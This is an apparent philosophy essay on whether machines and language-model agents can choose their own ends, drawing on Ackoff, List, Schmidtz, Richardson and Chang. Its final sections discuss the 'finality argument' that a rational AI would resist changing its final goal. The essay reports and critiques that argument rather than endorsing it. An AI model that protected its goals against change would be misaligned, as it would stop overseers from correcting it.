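Ackoff concludes that a purposeful system "selects ends as well as means and thus displays will". We can set this out as an argument:

1. The system can produce different outcomes while conditions stay constant, so it can change its goals.
2. Conditions don't settle which goal it pursues, so the system itself selects its ends.
3. The system selects its ends, so it displays will.

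The last step depends on another premise, that anything that selects its ends displays will. Ackoff neither states this premise nor argues for it. Without it, someone could agree that a machine selects its ends and still deny that it displays will.

The premise might be true by definition, if "displaying will" just means selecting ends. Saying that a system displays will would then add nothing to saying that it selects ends. Even Searle could agree that some machine had a will in this sense, since he would only be accepting a label.

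Other parts of the paper suggest Ackoff meant more than this. He says the members of an organisation have wills of their own and can exercise them. Slaves or unwilling prisoners may form a system, he says, but not an organisation if someone is forcing them to do what they don't want to do. This is will in the everyday sense, which a slave-owner overrides. If Ackoff means will in that sense, his premise is a substantial claim that needs defending.

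The premise has some merit. A prisoner breaks stones because a guard orders him to, while a sculptor breaks them because she has decided to make a statue. We would naturally say that she is exercising her will and he isn't, apparently because she chose her own goal.

But changing ends under constant conditions can also look like a failure of will. Suppose a man who has decided to give up smoking abstains on 70 of 100 days that are alike in every relevant way, and smokes on the other 30. By Ackoff's standard, he has shown that he can select different ends. Most people would say that his will was weak, and would have been stronger if he had abstained every day. Ackoff could fairly reply that a weak will is still a will. Even so, the man's switching is at best a sign that he has a will, and we still need to explain what having one involves.

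Ackoff adds that in an organism only the whole can display will. Its parts may be state-maintaining, goal-seeking or purposive, but they can't be purposeful. If he is right, a system can have a will that none of its components has. Even if the language model in the library's agent selects no ends when it runs alone, the model, memory, tools and loop might select ends when they work together.

### The disagreement over machines

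In 1971 Ackoff accepted that a machine could be purposeful, and he described one whose controller could be a computer using random numbers. He and the social scientist Fred Emery then extended the theory to people and groups in *On Purposeful Systems* (Ackoff and Emery, 1972). They start from the concepts of traditional mechanism and derive from them, in order, the concepts of function, choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness, which leads to a quantitative account of personality. They then discuss how purposeful systems interact, how social groups work and how people seek ideals. Finally, they redefine the theory's underlying structural concepts in technological terms to show that scientific concepts can depend on one another in a circle without harm.

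The order of these derivations suggests that being a mechanism doesn't by itself prevent a system from having purposes. But the book may not give a settled view that both men shared. Social Science That Actually Works' *Behind the Scenes*, a guide to an archive of notes and letters mostly by or about Emery, describes it as an "uneasy aggregate" of their ideas. They explored writing a sequel in 1982, but according to the guide, they spent two years trying to work together and ended up further apart.

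Ackoff's later classification leaves much less room for purposeful machines. In *Reflections on Systems and Their Models*, Ackoff and Gharajedaghi (1996) divide systems into deterministic, animate, social and ecological ones, based on whether the whole system has purposes and whether its parts do. In a deterministic system, such as a machine, neither the whole nor the parts have purposes. In an animate system, such as an organism, only the whole does. In a social system, both do. In an ecological system, the parts may have purposes, but the whole doesn't.

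In *Types of Systems and Models of Them*, Ackoff (2005) still described these classes as exclusive and exhaustive. His main concern was that people use the wrong model for a system, especially by treating social systems as organisms. A manager who thinks of a company this way might treat its employees as organs and forget that they have purposes of their own.

Ackoff's classification doesn't prove that machines can't have purposes. It sorts systems by whether the whole is purposeful and whether the parts are, which gives four classes. A machine that selected its ends but was built from parts that didn't would fall in the same class as animals. The machine that Ackoff described in 1971 seems to belong there, since he called it purposeful and its parts goal-seeking. He could refuse to call it animate because it isn't alive, but then his four classes would no longer cover every system. To exclude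 purposeful machines, he would need a separate argument that every machine is deterministic.

SEBoK's *Purposeful (glossary)*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, cites Ackoff's 1971 paper and counts humans "and sufficiently complex machines" as purposeful. The entry gives no test of how complex a machine has to be. Complexity isn't part of Ackoff's definition, and the machine he described had only three main parts.

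The glossary's definition is also easier to satisfy than Ackoff's. In SEBoK, a purposeful system is free to determine the goals it needs "to achieve an outcome", but people can give it a problem to solve, so the outcome might come from someone else. A driverless taxi that works out where to change lanes on the way to a passenger's destination could qualify, depending on how much freedom the definition requires. Under Ackoff's definition, the taxi would also have to be able to choose a different destination while its instructions and surroundings stayed the same.

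SEBoK's *Purposive (glossary)* classes most machines and software as purposive, along with humans performing set tasks on demand. Here too the engineers depart from Ackoff, who classifies systems by what they can do. A clerk filling in forms on her manager's orders could put them down and go fishing, so by Ackoff's definition she is purposeful the whole time. In the glossary's usage, she is purposive while she fills in the forms and could become purposeful when she decides how to spend her lunch hour. The library's agent might likewise change class when it finished transcribing the letters, even though nobody had altered the program.

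## Whether the definition can tell choice from chance or hidden causes

A saved copy makes Ackoff's test easy to run on a computer but hard to pass. If an investigator restores an ordinary program's memory exactly and keeps its surroundings the same, the program will do what it did before. If it pursued A the first time, it will pursue A every time, and the same is true of B.

The problem is the phrase "constant conditions", which might mean that everything about the system and its surroundings stays exactly the same. On this strict reading, no deterministic system can change its goals under constant conditions, because its complete state at one moment allows only one future. Deterministic computers therefore fail the test. If people are deterministic, they fail it too, and Ackoff's most familiar examples of purposeful systems are not purposeful.

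The phrase might instead mean that certain properties stay the same while others vary. Ackoff seems to intend this, since he includes only relevant properties in a system's state. But this reading makes it very easy for a system to count as purposeful. A cleaning robot might flip a coin every morning, then sweep the hall, in either direction, if the coin lands heads and wash the windows if it lands tails. The caretaker records the same conditions every morning, yet the robot pursues different ends and can reach the same end in different ways, so it displays will by Ackoff's definition.

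Quantum randomness doesn't help the definition tell choice from chance. Suppose the robot uses the decay of a radioactive atom instead of a coin, and nothing determines when the atom decays. This robot can change its goals even if its complete physical state stays the same. On the strict reading, the robot therefore has a will, but the caretaker doesn't have one if human beings are deterministic.

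### The hidden counter

A second robot has, instead of a coin, a counter that goes up by one every second. When the caretaker presses the start button, the robot sweeps the hall if the count is even and washes the windows if it is odd. The caretaker doesn't know about the counter and presses the button at a different time each morning. After 100 mornings, he has recorded 52 sweepings and 48 window washings in no apparent order, so the robot looks purposeful.

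Then an engineer opens the case and shows the caretaker the counter. Once he includes the count in the robot's state, he finds that an even count always leads to sweeping and an odd one to washing windows. The state determines which goal the robot pursues, so the robot is purposive at most. The robot is the same as before, but the caretaker has added the count to his list of relevant properties.

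Ackoff's definition leaves another gap because it refers to a system's "(internal or external) state". If only the external state has to stay the same, the robot remains purposeful even after the engineer finds the counter, because the counter is inside it. Requiring both states to stay the same would close this gap, but someone would still have to decide how much of the internal state to include.

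Computers often produce "random" numbers in much the same way. A program calculates a long series of random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a study of copyright and generative AI, notes that the randomness in these systems' output depends on a seed. If the random numbers in Ackoff's own purposeful machine came from a seed, the machine would stop being purposeful as soon as an observer counted the seed as part of its state.

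A choice can have a hidden cause and still be a choice. Suppose a woman buys soup on some days and cake on others, and her doctor notices that she buys soup whenever she has a sore throat. The sore throat explains her choice, but the choice is still hers because a sore throat is a reason to want soup, whereas an even count isn't a reason to sweep a hall. Ackoff's definition doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on whether the state determines the goal, not on whether anything in the state is a reason to pursue it.

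### Sampling temperature

Language models raise the same problem, and engineers can adjust how much chance affects their output. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and that a sampling procedure draws each token from a probability distribution. The network gives every possible token a score, and a setting called temperature determines how strongly the probabilities favour tokens with high scores. Engineers typically use this setting when they run a model, not when they train it.

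Suppose, to keep things simple, that the library's agent chooses its goal with a single token: "A" for testing the conjecture or "B" for tidying the records. The network gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. At temperature *T*, the probability of A is

e^(2/*T*) ÷ (e^(2/*T*) + e^(1/*T*))

where e is about 2.718. At a temperature of 1, this is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. A lower temperature widens the gap between the probabilities and a higher one narrows it:

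| Temperature | Tests the conjecture | Tidies the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than 99.99% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 52% | 48% |

At a temperature of exactly zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

Over 100 trials, the agent's record would look much like a purposeful system's at a temperature of 1 and like a goal-seeking system's at a temperature near zero. Yet the network and its scores are the same in both cases, and only the temperature, which an engineer sets, is different. It's hard to believe that this setting could determine whether the agent has a will.

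By Ackoff's measure, the temperature setting also affects what the agent values, because he defines relative value as a probability of producing an outcome. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the relative value of testing the conjecture from 0.73 to 0.88, although the engineer hasn't made the agent any more interested in prime numbers.

Sampling isn't pure chance, however. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) describes tests in which researchers asked language models to flip a coin at temperatures up to 1.5. It notes that a fair flip requires more than noisy sampling, because the model must also give heads and tails the right probabilities. Likewise, the library agent's 73–27 split reflects what the network learned in training, and chance only determines which goal the agent pursues on a particular run.

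*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) compares this kind of variation with a human speaker's. In its example, a speaker named Sita can choose freely among many ways of expressing the same belief. But a model at any temperature above zero can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, and sensitivity to context doesn't explain the difference. An agent's goals can vary in the same way. The agent may tidy the records on one run and test the conjecture on the next, even if nothing about the first run made tidying more worthwhile.

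Letting the model set its own temperature wouldn't change this. *The Free Will Equation* (2025), a speculative paper, describes a hypothetical language model that raises its temperature when a prompt is ambiguous and lowers it when the task calls for precision. Such a model would control how much chance affected its output, but it still wouldn't decide the result of each random draw.

The case is less clear if the agent writes out its reasoning before it chooses. A chance word early on might lead it to consider how much trouble the messy records cause the librarians, and it might then give tidying the higher score. Chance has influenced which reasons the agent considers, and those reasons have influenced its goal. This happens to people too. A man who overhears a conversation about Lisbon and later decides to go there has still decided for himself.

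### List's reply on determinism

Christian List's *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) offers a way to defend the coarser reading of "constant conditions". List agrees that a free action requires the ability to do otherwise, but denies that determinism removes this ability.

Some philosophers say that a person could have done otherwise if they would have succeeded had they tried. List thinks this is too weak, because it would cover someone with an obsession that keeps them from ever trying to do anything else. He requires that doing otherwise be actually possible for the agent, and his argument depends on the level at which we describe the agent.

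At the physical level, determinism means that if two possible histories of the world are the same up to some moment, they stay the same forever. At the level of agency, we describe people by their beliefs, desires and options, and many different physical states fit the same description. Suppose exactly three arrangements of atoms fit the description "Brutus is deciding whether to murder Caesar". Two of them lead to the murder, and in the third he puts his dagger away. Each arrangement allows only one future, but the description fits all three, so at the level of agency Brutus could do either.

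List takes this level seriously because he thinks the best guide to what exists in any field is the best science of that field. The best theories of human behaviour, such as decision theory, assume that people have more than one option. Adding an option can change what these theories predict even if nobody chooses it. Similarly, a judge who asks whether a murderer could have done otherwise is asking about the murderer's capacities as an agent, not about every atom in his body. List accepts that his defence would fail if psychology turned out to be deterministic.

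List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, extends the argument to computers. A machine's logic gates may allow only one outcome even though the best way to explain what the machine does is to treat it as an agent with several options. An agent's choices can also be predictable. List's friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink at a restaurant, but each time he could order wine.

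This helps with the temperature puzzle. Many exact prompts fit the description "an agent with a free week and two worthwhile projects", and a slightly different wording might give tidying the higher score. At that level of description, the agent could have alternatives even at a temperature of zero.

Several philosophers doubt that determinism is confined to the physical level. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a probabilistic model from assumptions that he thinks List must accept. In this model, physical determinism does remove an agent's alternatives. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical facts matter to what an agent can do. In *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept that List's model is formally consistent but find it philosophically inadequate.

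The hidden counter helps explain their worry. The caretaker thought both goals were open to the robot until he learned the count, and perhaps we think both courses were open to Brutus only because we don't know about his atoms. List could reply that the counter gives the caretaker a simple and much better theory of the robot, whereas a list of Brutus's atoms wouldn't give a historian a better theory of Brutus. That difference is real, but it concerns how best to explain Brutus, and someone could accept it and still doubt that he was able to spare Caesar.

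### The coin-flipper's alternatives

List's distinction between levels applies to a coin toss as well as to Brutus's choice, so it doesn't separate choice from chance. Many exact physical states fit the description "a coin is spinning in the air", and some lead to heads and others to tails. At that level of description, both results are therefore possible even if physics is deterministic. List notes that his model can show how chance arises in a deterministic world.

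He has the further condition needed to exclude the coin-flipping robot. He would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as making choices explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. A chess computer fails this test, in his view, because we can describe it just as well by a rule that takes each position on the board to the next. The coin-flipping robot also fails, because the rule "heads, it sweeps; tails, it washes the windows" covers its choice of goals, and adding that it wanted to sweep explains nothing more.

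The library's agent is a harder case. List thinks we may have good reason to treat an AI system as making choices if it is too complex to explain practically in any other way. Describing the agent as having goals might well explain why it considered testing the conjecture and tidying the records but never considered deleting the letters. But List also says that good explanations usually show why one thing happened rather than another. The agent may have tidied the records on this run, rather than testing the conjecture, because the sampler happened to draw the less likely token.

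In *Two intuitions about free will*, Rabinowicz and List (2014) say that an action isn't free if "non-intentional randomization" merely picked it, because the agent must also endorse it. Their example is Martin Luther, who refused in 1521 to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. On their account, he could have renounced it, but refusing was the only course he endorsed. They represent endorsement with a function that takes an agent's history so far and gives the set of possible futures the agent endorses. For a rational agent, these could be the futures that follow from choosing whatever has the highest expected utility.

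This function's output for the library's agent isn't obvious. If the agent endorses only the goal with the higher score, then at a temperature of 1 it acts against its own judgement 27% of the time. If it endorses both goals, sampling just picks between two acceptable options.

Ville Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that endorsement doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a woman sees good reasons to do A and not B. If her reasons don't determine what she does, she may do B anyway, and to that extent she responds less well to her reasons. A one-in-a-million chance of this would hardly matter, but any effect would be for the worse. Kokko would therefore let the choice itself be deterministic and look elsewhere in our description of the mind for the openness that freedom needs. Rabinowicz (2024), in *Two intuitions about free will*, says the joint proposal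 needs elaboration but thinks it was on the right track. He maintains that an agent's endorsement must cause a free action without making it inevitable.

Kokko seems right about cases where the reasons clearly favour one goal. On his argument, the agent has better control at a temperature near zero than at 1, although it would show Ackoff's sign of will only at 1. When the reasons are evenly balanced, though, picking at random does no harm and is much better than spending the week undecided.

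### Three repairs

Ackoff's definition might still work with an extra condition that excludes systems that choose by coin or counter but not people. One candidate is that a system's choices must depend on what is at stake. Suppose the caretaker has just varnished the hall floor, so that sweeping would ruin it, and has told both robots so. The coin-flipping robot still sweeps if the coin lands heads, and the other robot still sweeps if the count is even, whereas a human cleaner would wash the windows instead.

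The library's agent could pass this test at any ordinary temperature. If it finds a letter showing that someone has already proved the conjecture, its scores for testing and tidying might change from 2 and 1 to 0 and 2. At a temperature of 1, the probability of testing would then fall from 73% to 12%. Near zero, the agent would switch from almost always testing to almost always tidying. The result of this test is therefore the same at both temperatures, while the result of Ackoff's test differs between them.

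List's account of control requires something similar. An intention controls an action if the agent wouldn't act without the intention and would act with it in other similar circumstances. These conditions alone are too weak, because the coin's landing heads makes this kind of difference to whether the robot sweeps. Whatever makes the difference must also be something like a goal.

But a system can respond to stakes without choosing its final end. A taxi company's software might send a car to the airport or to a charging station, depending on which would earn more. Its choices shift with the stakes, but the company has set profit as the end. To test whether a system responds to stakes, an investigator also has to change the conditions, whereas Ackoff's definition requires keeping them the same.

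The definition could also require a chosen end to organise the means that follow, which would exclude a coin but not the coin-flipping robot. A woman who decides to spend a week in the mountains buys boots, reserves a bed in a hut and cancels Thursday's dinner. A coin doesn't organise anything, but the robot fetches a broom and moves the chairs once the coin has landed heads.

We also shouldn't exclude every agent that uses a coin. If the woman had flipped one to choose between the mountains and the sea, going to the mountains would still be her purpose once she had started packing. She would have used the coin because she liked both places, and she wouldn't have flipped it to decide whether to abandon her dog. Rabinowicz and List object to randomisation that is "non-intentional", which doesn't seem to apply to her, whereas the robot flips its coin only because its builder made it do so.

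The last candidate is persistence against disturbance, which Nagel used to define goal-directed behaviour. A robot that flips its coin again every ten seconds would keep dropping its broom to fetch a sponge, and we could hardly say it was trying to clean anything. Persistence also helps distinguish a language-model agent's goal from a passing remark. Once the choice is in the agent's record, it can influence everything the model produces afterwards. An investigator can test for this influence, for example by deleting some of the agent's results and seeing whether the agent calculates them again.

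Requiring persistence doesn't by itself exclude the original coin-flipping robot, which flips once and then works until the hall is clean. It also conflicts with Ackoff's emphasis on changing goals. A system that changed its goal every minute under constant conditions would fit his definition very well but might never achieve anything. By contrast, Rabinowicz and List describe a well-behaved agent as one who, if she endorses a course of action now, will continue to endorse it later, other things being equal.

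If we require both persistence and sensitivity to stakes, a system must keep its goal until something relevant changes, and then be able to give it up. This seems closer than Ackoff's criterion to what people mean by having a purpose. It excludes both cleaning robots but includes the taxi company's software, provided the software sticks to its plans. Unlike Ackoff's criterion, it doesn't treat changing goals under constant conditions as a sign of will.

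### Dependence on the observer

None of these conditions determines where a system ends and its surroundings begin. Ackoff admitted that systems are partly subjective, because what counts as the system and what counts as its environment depend on the researcher's interests. An architect may treat a house and its heating as one system, while a heating engineer treats the house as the environment of the heating. Ackoff even counted the compass, one of his state-maintaining systems, as static, because it virtually always points the same way.

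Whether the coin-flipping robot counts as purposeful depends on where the caretaker draws the boundary between the robot and its environment. If he treats the coin as part of the robot, the robot itself selects between its goals and is purposeful. If he treats the coin as part of the environment, each flip is like an instruction from outside, and the robot is purposive at most.

The same goes for the sampler in a language model. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Google's Gemini to estimate its own sampling temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. This is only weak evidence that the sampler lies outside the system, since some replies confused sampling temperature with body temperature.

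Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, more openly made purpose depend on the observer. He used his maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" against people who infer a system's purpose from its designers' good intentions. He once had to wait for car repairs while the manufacturer slowly moved spare parts between garages. The company might have seen this as a system for limiting the money tied up in stock, but to Beer it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He accepted that such examples could be absurd, and said they supported the idea that observers impute purposes to systems.

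Beer's maxim is useful if a company advertises an agent as free to choose its own projects and the agent always picks the same one. But it can't distinguish choice from chance. If a human cleaner and a coin-flipping robot each sweep the hall on half the mornings, they do the same thing, so by the maxim they have the same purpose.

David Abel, Barreto and colleagues generalize this kind of dependence in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a "reference frame", the set of commitments an observer makes beforehand. Observers may disagree about whether a learning program's random-number generator is part of the agent. They may also disagree about whether the program adapts, since one may count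 any change in its output as adaptation while another sees a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input.

Goals depend on the frame too. If a broken thermostat always sets a room to 20 degrees, an observer could say that keeping the room at 20 degrees is its goal. Abel and colleagues also point out that any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone what a system is trying to achieve, and needs some further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

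Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. They leave open how an observer should choose one, but mention Dennett's standard of predictive power as a possible guide. By that standard, some frames are better than others. A caretaker who includes the hidden counter can predict the robot's goal every morning, while one who leaves it out will be wrong about half the time. But predictive power doesn't settle whether the coin is part of the coin-flipping robot, because both ways of drawing the boundary lead to the same predictions.

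A property can be real even if it depends on a frame of reference. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and both are facts. Engineers could likewise report that an agent is purposeful relative to a stated boundary and list of properties. This approach works less well for will in the everyday sense, which Ackoff relied on when he wrote about slaves and prisoners. A slave-owner who considers only the harvest relevant could describe a slave so coarsely that the slave seems to produce the same outcome every day, but the slave would still have a will of his own.

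## Whether a final end can be chosen

We could exclude software that only serves a taxi company's profits by counting a system as purposeful only if it chooses its final ends as well as its instrumental ones. But there is an argument that nobody, human or machine, can choose a final end for a reason.

Suppose a postman retires and takes up the cello. The argument goes like this:

1. He chose the cello either by some standard or by none.
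2. If he chose it by a standard, such as what would keep him busy, then he plays as a means to meeting that standard, and playing isn't a final end.
3. If he chose it by no standard, his choice was arbitrary, and he had no reason for it.
4. Therefore, if playing the cello is a final end for him, he didn't choose it for a reason.

We can then ask how he came to care about being busy. Either he used another standard to choose this, which raises the same question, or he just found himself caring about it. Unless the chain of standards goes on forever, it ends with one he had no reason to choose.

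The first premise holds because either there was a standard or there wasn't. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the second or third premise.

### Aristotle and Hume on reasoning about ends

The conclusion fits a long tradition. Aristotle said in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means, not ends. On this view, a doctor works out how to cure her patient, but not whether to. David Hume called reason the slave of the passions, meaning that our desires determine our ends and we use reason to find the means. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954 that reason has nothing to do with the choice of ends. In a review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver remarks that maxims like these imply that the reasoning named in the book's title is impossible.

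Aristotle's remark leaves more room than Hume's for choosing a final end. Aristotle thought we deliberate about what an end consists in, as well as about the tools for reaching it. A two-mile run, for example, is itself exercise, not a tool for getting it. Some commentators conclude that a person who works out what her final end consists in is already deliberating about that end. David Schmidtz disagrees in *Choosing Ends* (2008), arguing that a man can wonder whether to wear a maroon tie without wondering whether to wear a suit.

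### Ends that consist in finding other ends

Schmidtz has his own account, first published in 1994, of how we can reason about final ends. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to do something. She decides to become a surgeon and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier end, settling on a career, a "maieutic" end, from the Greek word for midwifery. A maieutic end is achieved by coming to have other ends.

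This is an objection to the second premise. Kate chose surgery by a standard, because it gave her the career she wanted. It doesn't follow that she operates on people in order to settle on a career, since she has already settled on one. Schmidtz argues that the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it. He says he may have nurtured his love of writing because it would help him get a university job. That would explain why he acquired the love, but he might well go on writing after he retires.

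We can tell the two cases apart by considering what happens when the earlier end is gone. If Kate became a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would lose her reason for being a surgeon. If she became one to settle on a career, that end is gone once she has chosen one, but she remains devoted to surgery.

A critic could reply that Kate may still pursue everything for the sake of a broader end. Schmidtz thinks that behind particular searches, for a career or a spouse or a cause, there is a general end of finding things to live for, and unlike the search for a career, this one may never finish. He answers the objection with the death of Kate's husband. If her husband had been only a means of having someone to live for, she would start looking for a replacement. She can't, because she had become devoted to him in particular. The example is persuasive about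 husbands, and there is no obvious reason why it shouldn't apply to some careers too.

The regress can also restart further back if we ask why Kate wants things to live for. Schmidtz replies that having them strengthens her will to survive. This will begins as an instinct, but once she has a career and a family, she also needs to survive to pursue them. The chain of reasons therefore forms a circle in which every end has some support. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad because it starts the process and is then left behind.

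Schmidtz claims only that the choice of a final end can be rational, not that the end itself is. A fanatic who lived for his cause could complete the circle as well as Kate could. Schmidtz also admits that someone with no wish to live would need some other desire to get started, such as a wish for happiness or a dislike of boredom. So something unchosen has to come first, but Schmidtz makes a good case that it need not keep controlling what the person pursues.

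His account is weaker on why Kate should choose surgery over something else, though he does offer some standards. An end should make her feel that she is doing something important, suit her talents, and be hard enough to absorb her without overwhelming her. Jazz guitar fails for Kate because her friends find her playing intolerable. But several ends may meet these standards, and then, Schmidtz says, the best she can do is pick one and hope to grow into it. He compares her to a man who needs a car and finds that none is clearly the best. At some point, buying one is plainly more sensible than continuing to look.

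On this account, the postman may have an excellent reason to take up an instrument, and good reasons to take up the cello, without having any reason to prefer the cello to the clarinet. The conclusion of the regress argument is plausible only if choosing something for a reason requires a reason that rules out every alternative. Most of our choices of means wouldn't meet that standard either.

### Making a vague end specific

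Henry Richardson's reply starts from ends that people already have but have not yet made definite. For example, a woman wants to be a good mother and has to work out what that involves. The central idea of his doctoral work, summarised in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, is that she should specify this end so that it fits best with all her other ends. Trained perception of her situation helps her notice which of those ends are at stake. The approach draws on Aristotle's notion of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and extends to ultimate ends. Richardson developed the theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), which he describes in *Selected works on Practical Reasoning* as an argument against a long tradition of belief in the limits of deliberation.

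Suppose the woman also values honesty. She might first think that a good mother protects her children from every disappointment. Then she realizes that this would mean lying to them about their school results, and she comes to think that a good mother helps her children cope with bad news. She changed her view to make her ends fit together, but it would be odd to say that she now helps her children as a means to that fit. Similarly, a man who gives up a belief because it contradicts three others doesn't hold those three in order to be consistent. If this is right, specification is another exception to the second premise.

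Schmidtz's remark about the tie suggests a possible objection. Perhaps the woman has only decided what being a good mother consists in, and her end stayed the same throughout. That seems right for the tie, because the man knew what a suit was before he chose one, but wrong for the woman, whose first idea of a good mother was too vague to act on. She now wants something she didn't want before, and would reject some things she used to aim at.

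Fit with a person's other ends is a limited standard, because two specifications might fit equally well. Fit also depends on the ends she already has, so a person whose ends were all cruel could specify a new one that matched them perfectly. Richardson's method lets someone revise any of her ends in light of the rest, but she needs some ends to begin with.

### Commitment when reasons run out

Ruth Chang disputes the third premise. She accepts that reasons sometimes don't determine which option to choose, but denies that the choice is then arbitrary. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) begins with an example in which you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. If the two were exactly equal, then adding whipped cream that definitely improved the pie would make it better than the sorbet. But you might still find that neither is better. In that case the sorbet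 and the plain pie were not equal, even though neither was better than the other.

Chang says that such options are "on a par", meaning that they are in the same neighbourhood of value but very different in kind. She thinks many of the large choices in life are like this. Someone torn between philosophy and law may find that a slightly higher salary at the law firm doesn't settle the matter, though it would if the careers were exactly equal. Flipping a coin is a sensible way to choose between equals, but Chang thinks it would be irrational when careers are on a par.

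The person can instead make a commitment. Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts about the options or from the person's desires, from will-based reasons, which a person creates by committing to some feature of an option. If the undecided student commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, she creates a new reason and may now have most reason to become a philosopher. Another student with the same given reasons could commit to the security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer. Given reasons still set limits, so nobody can create a sufficient reason for murder by committing to it.

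She could also drift into law because it is the easiest path or will please her parents, without standing behind either reason. Chang doesn't call drifting irrational, but she thinks that only commitment makes a person the author of her reasons. Two students could therefore take the same law course when only one of them has chosen law in the fuller sense.

An obvious objection to Chang's account is that the student gets her new reason by committing, so she can't have committed for that reason. The regress then restarts, because we can ask whether she made the commitment by a standard or by none. Chang replies that a commitment is a source of reasons and doesn't have to be a response to one. Chang (2013), in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, supports this with the example of romantic love. A promise gives someone a reason because of an existing general rule that people should keep their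 promises. Chang argues that no such rule explains the special reasons committed partners have, and that the commitment itself must be the source of those reasons.

That is plausible about love, but even Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, grants that a capacity to create reasons by willing them seems mysterious. A commitment in Chang's sense can also lapse a moment later, if the person finds that she can no longer stand behind it, and a reason that vanishes whenever she stops willing it looks rather like a strong preference. Chang does show that the regress leaves out a possibility. The student's given reasons narrowed the options to two good ones, and she then chose between them neither by calculation nor at random.

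In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang suggests designing AI systems that recognise when options are on a par and then leave the choice to a human being's commitment. A library's agent built this way would work out that testing the conjecture and tidying the records were on a par, and then wait for a librarian to choose. No librarian is available in the free week, so the agent would have to wait until one came back.

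### Why a rational machine might keep its goal

Some writers on AI have argued that a rational machine would refuse to change its final end even if it could. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) calls this the "finality argument" and attributes it to several people, including the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The argument is that a rational agent judges every possible action by its current final end. Changing that end would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent won't change it.

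Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose final goal is to make paper clips. It expects to make a million paper clips if it keeps this goal, or a million staples and only a thousand paper clips if it adopts the goal of making staples instead. After switching, it would be well satisfied with the staples. But it has to decide now, by its present goal, so it compares a million paper clips with a thousand.

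Totschnig also gives a second form of the argument. To justify changing its final goal, an agent would need a higher-ranking goal, and by definition no goal ranks higher than the final one. This version is very close to the regress, and it assumes that an agent can reasonably adopt a goal only as a means to another.

Schmidtz's paper isn't about machines, but it suggests two gaps in the argument. One is that a new final end can serve an old one. A man might eat more healthily if he learned to love broccoli for its taste than if he ate it for his health, so his concern for his health gives him a reason to acquire the taste. The other is that an agent's original end may be maieutic, meaning that the agent achieves it by acquiring a new end. A machine built to find itself a worthwhile project, for example, doesn't defeat its goal when it settles on one.

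The other gap in the finality argument is that people don't protect all their ends. Schmidtz imagines Ulysses sailing toward the Sirens. If Ulysses expected their song to destroy his liking for broccoli, he would simply plan to eat something else. Because he expects it to destroy his wish to survive, he has himself tied to the mast. He wants to survive whether or not he will still want to later, but he wants to eat broccoli only if he will still like it. The finality argument works for a machine whose goal is like Ulysses' wish to survive. Making as many paper clips as possible is such a goal, because it concerns the number of paper clips and not what the machine will want. But rationality alone doesn't require every final end to be like this.

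### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig wants to show that a machine could be autonomous in the sense philosophers take from Kant, which means deciding for itself what its goal will be. He first considers two easy objections to the finality argument and admits that neither is conclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest goals, so machines might too. Defenders of the argument answer that evolution left people with a muddle of competing drives and no final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine a single clear one. The second is that turning the universe into paper clips seems stupid. Defenders answer that it seems stupid to us, but that a machine needn't share our judgement.

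Totschnig mainly objects to the finality argument's assumption that what an agent ultimately wants is separate from what it believes about the world. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Totschnig thinks that a machine's beliefs affect both what its goal means and whether it regards the goal as valid.

On meaning, he borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. A machine that had used up all the world's paper, and everyone who might use a paper clip, would have to decide whether its bent wires were still paper clips. If it decided that they weren't, it would have a reason to stop before reaching that point. A technical description of the wire in fractions of a metre wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and so depends on physics that might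 turn out to be confused. Similarly, a modern chemist told to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would wonder what to do.

This part of the argument is strong, and it resembles Richardson's account of specification, in which a vague end also becomes definite as the agent learns more. But defenders can say that the machine still has the same goal and has only found out more about it. Totschnig anticipates this and replies that nobody can predict where the reinterpretation will lead, so for practical purposes the machine decides what its goal is. That doesn't quite follow, because an unpredictable reinterpretation can still serve a fixed goal. For example, a translator can be trying throughout to say what the poet meant, even if nobody could have predicted her version of a difficult poem.

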